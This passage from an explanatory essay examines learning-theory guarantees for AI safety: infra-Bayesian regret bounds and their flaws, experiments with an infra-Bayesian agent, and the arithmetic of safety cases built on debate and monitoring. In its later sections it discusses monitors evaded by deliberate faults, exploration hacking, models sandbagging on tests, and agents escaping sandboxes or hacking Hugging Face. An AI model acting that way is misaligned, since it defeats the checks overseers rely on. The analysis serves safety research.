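Laws don't automatically remove the flaw. Matolcsi's infra-Bayesian version also assigns a loss to one of the observations. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 adds a loss of 10 and a 0 adds none, on top of the loss from the agent's action. Under a law that allows any sequence, Murphy, the imaginary opponent, does the most damage by always choosing 1, for a loss of 10 per round. To keep the agent taking the bad action, Murphy would have to choose 0 every other round. The average loss would then be only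 6 per round, 5 from the observations and 1 from the action. Murphy therefore has no reason to exploit the flaw, and the policy's infra-Bayesian regret stays low. Under a law that makes the observations partly random, the pattern soon breaks by chance, as before. But in a real environment that alternates, the agent still takes the bad action in every round.

A broader class solves this case, because a two-state machine can produce an alternating sequence. Matolcsi then considers a sequence with a 1 in every round whose number is *square-free*, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on), and a 0 in every other round. No finite-state machine produces this sequence. An ordinary learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state machines could have low regret in its class and still take the bad action for ever on this sequence.

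Partial laws help here. For example, one partial law requires the observation to be 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves all other rounds open. A machine that counts to 36 can keep track of which rounds these are. The square-free sequence obeys this law, although the law is far from a full description of it.

About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so the agent loses about 6.08 units per round on this sequence. If the sequence also makes the agent take the bad action, the loss rises to 7.08. Under the law, a third of the rounds must have a 0, so an agent that always takes the good action loses at most 6.67 per round. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.41 per round under this law, and an agent with low regret can't follow it.

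The regret bound rules out the flaw only if the law is detailed enough. If the law required a 0 only in every fourth round, Murphy could cause a loss of 7.5 without exploiting the flaw, and the bound would permit the flaw again. In these examples, the law protects the agent only if good luck beyond what the law guarantees reduces the agent's loss by less than the bad action increases it.

Matolcsi thinks the main hope for infra-Bayesianism is a set of laws small enough for an agent to store, but close enough to every environment the agent is likely to meet that no serious flaw remains. He leaves open whether such a set exists and what "likely to meet" should mean. The example shows an advantage over ordinary hypotheses, but it required a law chosen with the sequence in mind.

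Requiring the agent to follow the best possible policy for its prior is stronger than requiring low regret, but it doesn't always help either. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent's observations form a Morse code message that promises a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking a bad action until a certain round. The good observations never come, and a new message apologizes and makes another promise. If the prior gives much more weight to honest messages than to false ones, the agent may obey for a large part of its life. The class of environments contains no traps and is learnable, but it doesn't include environments that keep sending false messages. Matolcsi thinks a similar prior over laws could cause the same failure.

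More natural priors may avoid this. He cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor that favours short programs. If every even-numbered bit in a sequence is the same, the predictor learns this even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The theorem doesn't settle the case where the even-numbered bits are random with a fixed probability, and it concerns a predictor whose predictions don't affect what happens next.

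### The hot stove

Matolcsi also worries about how an infra-Bayesian agent acts after unexpected good luck. Suppose the agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. On a day when it rains and the agent stubs its toe, events match its assumption that Murphy will make everything it can't model go badly, and it stays away from the stove. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. If these pleasant events are worth more than avoiding a burn, Murphy would not have arranged them just to trick the agent into touching the stove. The regret bound then doesn't limit what the agent does next, so it may touch the stove.

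In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy called this a misinterpretation. The agent might touch the stove to explore hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and it couldn't learn without exploring. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times, and he found it strange that a change in the weather could cancel a guarantee about the stove.

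Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but expected a natural algorithm such as UCB to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Kosoy then suggested a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal under a little added noise in the environment. Kosoy soon withdrew the suggestion, because two laws, one more specific than the other, can both be true, and in general no policy is optimal for both.

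An example from Kosoy's comment shows how weak the ordinary requirement can be. An unpleasant observation adds a loss of 1, and action b adds a loss of 0.1. Pleasant observations and action a add none. Under the law that allows anything, always taking a is optimal, but so is taking b after every pleasant observation and a otherwise. The second policy is optimal because Murphy can only trigger the extra loss of 0.1 by choosing a pleasant observation, which avoids a loss of 1. If every observation is pleasant, this policy incurs about 100,000 units of unnecessary loss over a million rounds, yet its infra-Bayesian regret is still zero.

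Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally. With a rich enough prior, the agent can never rule out that touching it has some benefit, so it can never finish exploring. This may be a correct account of learning, but it is a serious limitation for a safety claim. An email agent that had learned not to send payroll files to strangers could start sending them again after an unusually good week without exceeding its regret bound.

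Matolcsi considers adding laws that limit the average loss from everything the agent doesn't understand. Moderate good luck would then no longer be surprising. But it is hard to choose the period to average over. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break the law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law depends on the horizon, which can make a class unlearnable. For example, under one horizon-dependent law, a stove burns for the first half of the agent's life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this law only by spending half its life getting burned.

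### The algorithm and the loss in the theorem

The discussion so far assumes that the agent runs the algorithm in the theorem. A bound for IUCB or E2D doesn't apply to a deep network trained by another method, even if the network performs the same task, and Kosoy doesn't claim that it does. In an exchange with another reader of a critical review by Matolcsi, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as "just a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm". On this view, low regret is a standard that a good agent should meet.

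In another discussion, Kosoy made the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, must have average regret that vanishes in the long run under some natural prior, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that transformers may already be learning with a prior of the kind the theory needs, one that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and allows fast computation. Kosoy nevertheless gives research on deep learning a low priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable.

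The claim is plausible because similar training methods work on a wide range of tasks. But without the prior and the rate, it doesn't give a numerical bound for the email agent. Even if the claim were proved, it would not cover environments outside the class. Matolcsi's alternating policy also has very low regret under a natural class of hypotheses.

Matolcsi doubts that real AI systems will come close enough to the ideal for the theory to predict what they do. He grants that the approach can work, as it does in chess. Minimax, the perfect but impossibly slow method, never falls for scholar's mate, a quick checkmate that catches beginners. From this we can predict, without studying Garry Kasparov's brain or the program AlphaZero's network, that they won't fall for it either.

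But Matolcsi expects the first AI systems that could defeat humanity to be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, and able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, but Matolcsi doubts that a precise theory of ideal agents would have helped British generals predict his movements, or a teacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. He also expects developers to produce a powerful system by methods they don't understand before anyone can build one on clearer principles.

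Matolcsi makes clear that this is a judgement about the future. The chess example suggests a way to test it, which is to derive a specific prediction from the theory of ideal agents and check whether trained networks behave as predicted. An ideal agent's regret bound would not carry over to a network just because the two are generally similar, since the network could match the ideal agent in nearly every round and still differ in the rare one that matters.

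The bound also covers only losses that depend on what the agent does and observes, but people care about many things they never observe. One of Kosoy's examples is the number of people who suffer from malaria. The bound could instead use the expected value of the true loss, given what the agent has observed, but this averages over different possible worlds. Suppose a reply from the email agent causes a hidden leak in half of the worlds that fit its observations. The agent counts half a leak in every one of those worlds, and may accept that in exchange for quick replies. Its regret can be low by this measure even if every such reply leaks a file in the actual world.

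Kosoy's most developed proposal for giving an AI the right goal is *Physicalist Superimitation*. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which computations are running and which of them are agents. It would then identify its user as the agent with whom it had a short, tight loop of cause and effect just after it was switched on. It would infer the user's values from their behaviour before that point and choose the policy that best serves those values on average over the hypotheses. Because the AI infers these values only from the user's past behaviour, it has no incentive to change what the user wants.

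Kosoy calls the proposal informal and fairly speculative. It needs a mathematical test for which computations are agents and a way to infer their goals, and researchers haven't yet worked out either. The theory behind it has also included the *monotonicity principle*, which prevents the AI from treating any computation as worse than nothing. Matolcsi objects that such an AI would agree to create a hell in return for an ice cream. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy called the principle by far the biggest problem with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

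### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues described the first working infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026, and it gives some idea of how worst-case planning behaves in practice. They first gave it the same single probability distribution as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two made identical choices in four simple bandit problems. This was a check on the program, since the theory predicts that the two agents will act alike when there is only one distribution to consider.

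Another experiment had two arms whose chances of a reward could change in every round. The chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret could be at most 0.3 per round, when the chance was 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. A Bayesian agent whose prior favoured arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 per round, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The experiment shows that a poor prior can lead to higher regret. It involves no learning, because the infra-Bayesian agent chooses arm 2 whatever it observes.

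They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds $1 and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take the closed box alone. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this also tested planning.

The experiment closest to a safety problem is a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that reduces the reward by 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

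Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. One is greedy and always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Some of these agents started with the correct probability of a risky world and others with a badly wrong one:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
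|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

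Regret here is ordinary regret, measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. If so, each pull adds 9.6 to the regret, which means that in a risky world the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once and the misinformed greedy agent more than 60 times.

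The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing an estimate of how common risky worlds were, which is useful when nobody knows. But the greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well, so the advantage in this test came from caution, which a pessimistic prior also provided. The baselines didn't include other worst-case planning methods, such as robust reinforcement learning.

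The infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret when most worlds were safe. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the lower-reward arm in about 99 rounds out of 100. With only 1% of worlds risky, an agent that always pulled the dangerous arm would average at most about 10 regret per run from risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 40 to avoid this. A company might accept that if the catastrophe were bad enough, but then the loss function should assign the catastrophe a loss greater than 1,000.

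The experiment's name is also slightly misleading. After a catastrophe, the agent still has the same two arms and can choose the safe one, so the dangerous arm is not a trap in the sense of the Heaven and Hell example. The problem remains an ordinary bandit, which the learnability theorems cover.

All these problems have a finite number of outcomes, no changing states and very few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural networks, and say work on multi-step decisions is under way. Their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments don't reproduce the √T rates that Kosoy and Appel proved for other algorithms.

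## Using the three kinds together in a safety case

No result discussed so far can show by itself that the email agent is safe to use. A safety case can combine several results, and writing out the argument also shows which doubtful step it depends on most.

### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this version of the email agent is very unlikely to leak the payroll file in the coming year". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". The top claim splits into subclaims, and every branch must end in evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. An argument links each claim to whatever supports it. Some arguments divide a claim into parts. Others replace it with a claim that is easier to support, and the developer must explain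 why the replacement captures everything important. The case also lists *defeaters*, statements that would undermine the evidence if true, and gives the developer's answer to each.

Replacement is where people most easily misuse learning theory, and each of the six questions for checking a theorem suggests a possible defeater.

The developer also has to decide what the safety case covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world the designer controls, and argue for safety only under stated operating conditions. They usually consider harm from intended use and leave out attacks. The email agent's case needs to include attacks, because fraudsters are one of its main risks.

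All three kinds of claim could appear in that case. Suppose the engineers test the finished agent on fresh, labelled messages. A theorem then limits its error rate on messages from the same source, which gives this step a guarantee. The next subclaim is that next year's messages will come from that source. Nobody can prove this, but an alarm that compares incoming messages with the tested ones could warn when it stops being true. The alarm is a diagnostic if its error rates are known. A description helps the engineers choose the tests and conditions. For example, if their research suggests that the agent learned to obey anyone who signs as a manager, they should test it on forged signatures.

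Some assumptions come with a partial check. An infra-Bayesian agent, for example, assumes that one of the laws in its class is true. If its observations contradict every law in the class, that assumption is false. But the class can fit all the observations so far and still not contain a true law.

### The arithmetic of doubtful assumptions

Suppose a theorem limits the chance of a leak in the coming year to one in a million if its assumptions hold, and the engineers are 95% confident that they do. A leak can happen either with the assumptions true or with them false, so

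P(leak) ≤ P(leak, given that the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

The first term is at most 0.000001 and the second is 0.05, so the overall limit is 5.0001%. A theorem with a bound of one in a billion would lower this by only 0.0001 percentage points. Raising the engineers' confidence in the assumptions to 99% would lower it to about 1%.

The real risk may be much smaller than 5%, because a false assumption doesn't make a leak certain. If the engineers could show that the chance of a leak is at most 2% even when the assumptions fail, the overall limit would be about 0.1%. They would need separate evidence for the 2% limit, since the theorem doesn't apply when its assumptions are false.

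Most arguments rely on several assumptions, and each adds doubt. With ten assumptions that are each 99% likely to hold, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%, and is 9.6% if the assumptions are independent. Separate arguments for the same top claim reduce doubt. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. Buhl and colleagues hope that a decent safety case could combine flawed arguments in this way.

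The 5% also shouldn't be read as a rate. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent and a leak is certain if the assumptions fail. If each company had its own independent 5% risk, about 50 of them would have a leak. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how the agent works, there is a 95% chance of almost no leaks and a 5% chance of a leak at every company.

### Using a diagnostic to check an assumption

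An alarm that warns of a failed assumption can reduce the second term, which becomes the chance that the assumptions fail and nobody stops the agent in time. If the alarm misses 10% of failures and the company always responds quickly enough to the rest, the limit falls from 5% to 0.5%.

This calculation requires the 10% miss rate to hold for the failures that actually occur. Suppose the engineers measured it on ordinary changes, such as new clients and new kinds of invoice, but half of the real failures come from fraudsters who adjust their messages until the alarm doesn't go off. The alarm misses 10% of the ordinary failures and all of the fraudulent ones, so it misses 55% of all failures and the limit becomes 2.75%. If only the fraudulent messages cause leaks, the alarm doesn't reduce the risk.

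Adding another alarm may not help much. Two alarms that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much the layers reduce risk depends on how often they fail together. For example, two monitors that read the same chain of thought could both miss a plan that the model never writes down.

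A more capable model may be both more dangerous and harder to monitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. Anthropic has written hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers can't rule out that it could undermine monitoring or deliberately do badly on capability tests. For such a model, a miss rate measured on accidental faults is a poor guide to the miss rate on deliberate ones.

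The response must also be fast enough. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The email agent handles about 114 messages in an hour. That delay might be acceptable for a gradual drift in the mail, but it would be too late to stop the one message that leaks the payroll file.

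### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, describe their paper as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is a theory of training instead of test results. They imagine a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might spend 12 hours on a question and return something like a research paper before the datacentre is reset.

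People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the company trains the agent through *debate*. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards them accordingly. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, one player, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The game is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both.

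The case has four main claims. The last column sorts them by the definitions used here, which are not the paper's own:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play | A proof that efficient players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and checks for unexplored strategies | A theorem about what is possible, and candidate diagnostics |
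| An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the debate game, and tests of human judges | A conditional guarantee |
| The error rate stays below ε in use | Continued training during deployment | A conditional guarantee that depends on the claims above |
| An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A calculation based on expert judgement, which is none of the three kinds |

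For the first claim, a proof that good players exist doesn't show that SGD will find them. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that it can, from simpler games whose solutions a computer can find quickly. They worry most about *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The case therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but nobody yet knows how to get it.

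Singular learning theory has a small role here. One of several early ideas is to use susceptibilities to look for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, since such an effect might be a sign of exploration hacking. Used this way, the theory is a description that leads to a candidate diagnostic.

The second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would examine every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge evaluate each branch. M would take far too much computation to run, but the proof should show that debate gives nearly the same answers. A known obstacle is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither player can find with a realistic amount of computation.

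Even with that proof, M has to be right. The human judges must not make large systematic errors, and the simulated judges must imitate them well. M's answer must also stay the same when the input probabilities change slightly, a condition called *stability*. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank. They expect their protocol to give no answer when stability fails, which would make it less useful but not unsafe. They also describe how a false argument could win if it uses the same word with different meanings in different subclaims. Assumptions like these add to the second term in the arithmetic above.

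The third claim addresses the problem of a policy that the company freezes. The agent's training continues in use, so the regret bound covers its actions after deployment. If ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions, the total regret is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring constants, each term is 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 100,000 and the second is a million. Continued training makes the first term's average per decision negligible, but it doesn't remove the errors that the debate game doesn't penalise.

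The bound limits only the total error, so the fourth claim has to show that the remaining errors can't add up to sabotage. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, or ten bad actions on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run would be about one in four million. If we know only the average, the chance could be as high as one in three, because the agent could make 30 errors in a third of its runs and none in the rest. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error has the worst possible effect, but the calculation also needs an assumption about how errors cluster.

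Resetting the datacentre is supposed to stop errors from accumulating. If the agent could coordinate across runs, three ordinary runs with ten errors each would be enough for sabotage. The safety case also depends on the assumption that the agent cannot escape the datacentre. InfoCom mentions an incident in which one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. The sketch's datacentre has stricter isolation, but the incident shows why a developer should test this assumption.

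Buhl and colleagues list five areas for further research:

- Debate games that need less computation and don't rely on stability, prevent players from using terms inconsistently, and reduce the effect of human bias.
- Experiments on whether debate works in practice. It has helped judges when the debaters knew more than they did, but so far this hasn't carried over to cases with a smaller information advantage or none.
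- Exploration hacking, including how serious it is and how to detect or prevent it.
- High-stakes settings, where a few errors could be catastrophic and retraining would come too late. One idea is to run the debate on proposed actions before the agent takes them.
- The connection between honest answers and good behaviour, since an agent that answers questions correctly might still act badly.

They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their diagram treats every claim as true or false, though they would prefer probabilities in a real safety case. If each of the four main claims had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 40%, or 34% if the claims were independent. The sketch is still useful because it shows where a theorem would help and what else would have to be true.

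### What developers rely on

In practice, developers rely mainly on tests, containment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training and not deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so even a complete safety case under them would not support a claim about how a model behaves once deployed.

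The recommended safeguards include reviewing training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models run) and use live monitors that catch a high proportion of bad actions and can pause a run automatically. The blogger thezvi lists others in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, including worst-case stress tests, written dissents and approval by senior leaders.

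The safeguards in these accounts include no theorem from learning theory. The monitors and alignment tests are candidate diagnostics. A sandbox is closer to a guarantee, because it limits what a model can do regardless of what it has learned, but that argument comes from computer security and holds only while the sandbox contains the model. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. An escape from a sandbox counts toward the second term in the arithmetic, and a theorem that assumes perfect isolation would not have helped.

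By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. It also said it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends more on containment and monitoring. It gives alignment a larger role as models gain access to the outside world. The debate sketch also limits what the agent can reach, but its main argument is that training makes the agent honest.

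OpenAI's experience supports a basic lesson of learning theory, that tests should resemble real use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It now recommends that tests match the distribution and length of real tasks, which is close to the same-source condition in the standard bounds. OpenAI found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This evidence is encouraging, but it puts no limit on kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

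After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. That evidence is relevant only if a model's behaviour in small runs predicts its behaviour in large ones. A description of how behaviour changes with scale could support that assumption, and would be especially valuable if it predicted abrupt changes.

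One recent proposal does use a quantity from learning theory. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold, and to define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity equals e raised to the average loss per token in nats, so a loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would help decide when a company needs a safety case, but a low value is evidence of capability, not safety. The compression bounds for language models wouldn't help enforce such a threshold, because they limit how badly a model predicts and the threshold concerns how well it predicts.

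Critics doubt that procedures and tests are enough to make a safety case. thezvi thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement but wouldn't be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, so companies could gain approval without becoming safer.

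The debate sketch partly answers Westover, because it sets out what such a case would need. But it applies only where a few errors can't do great harm, and even there the sketch describes its argument as not yet strong.
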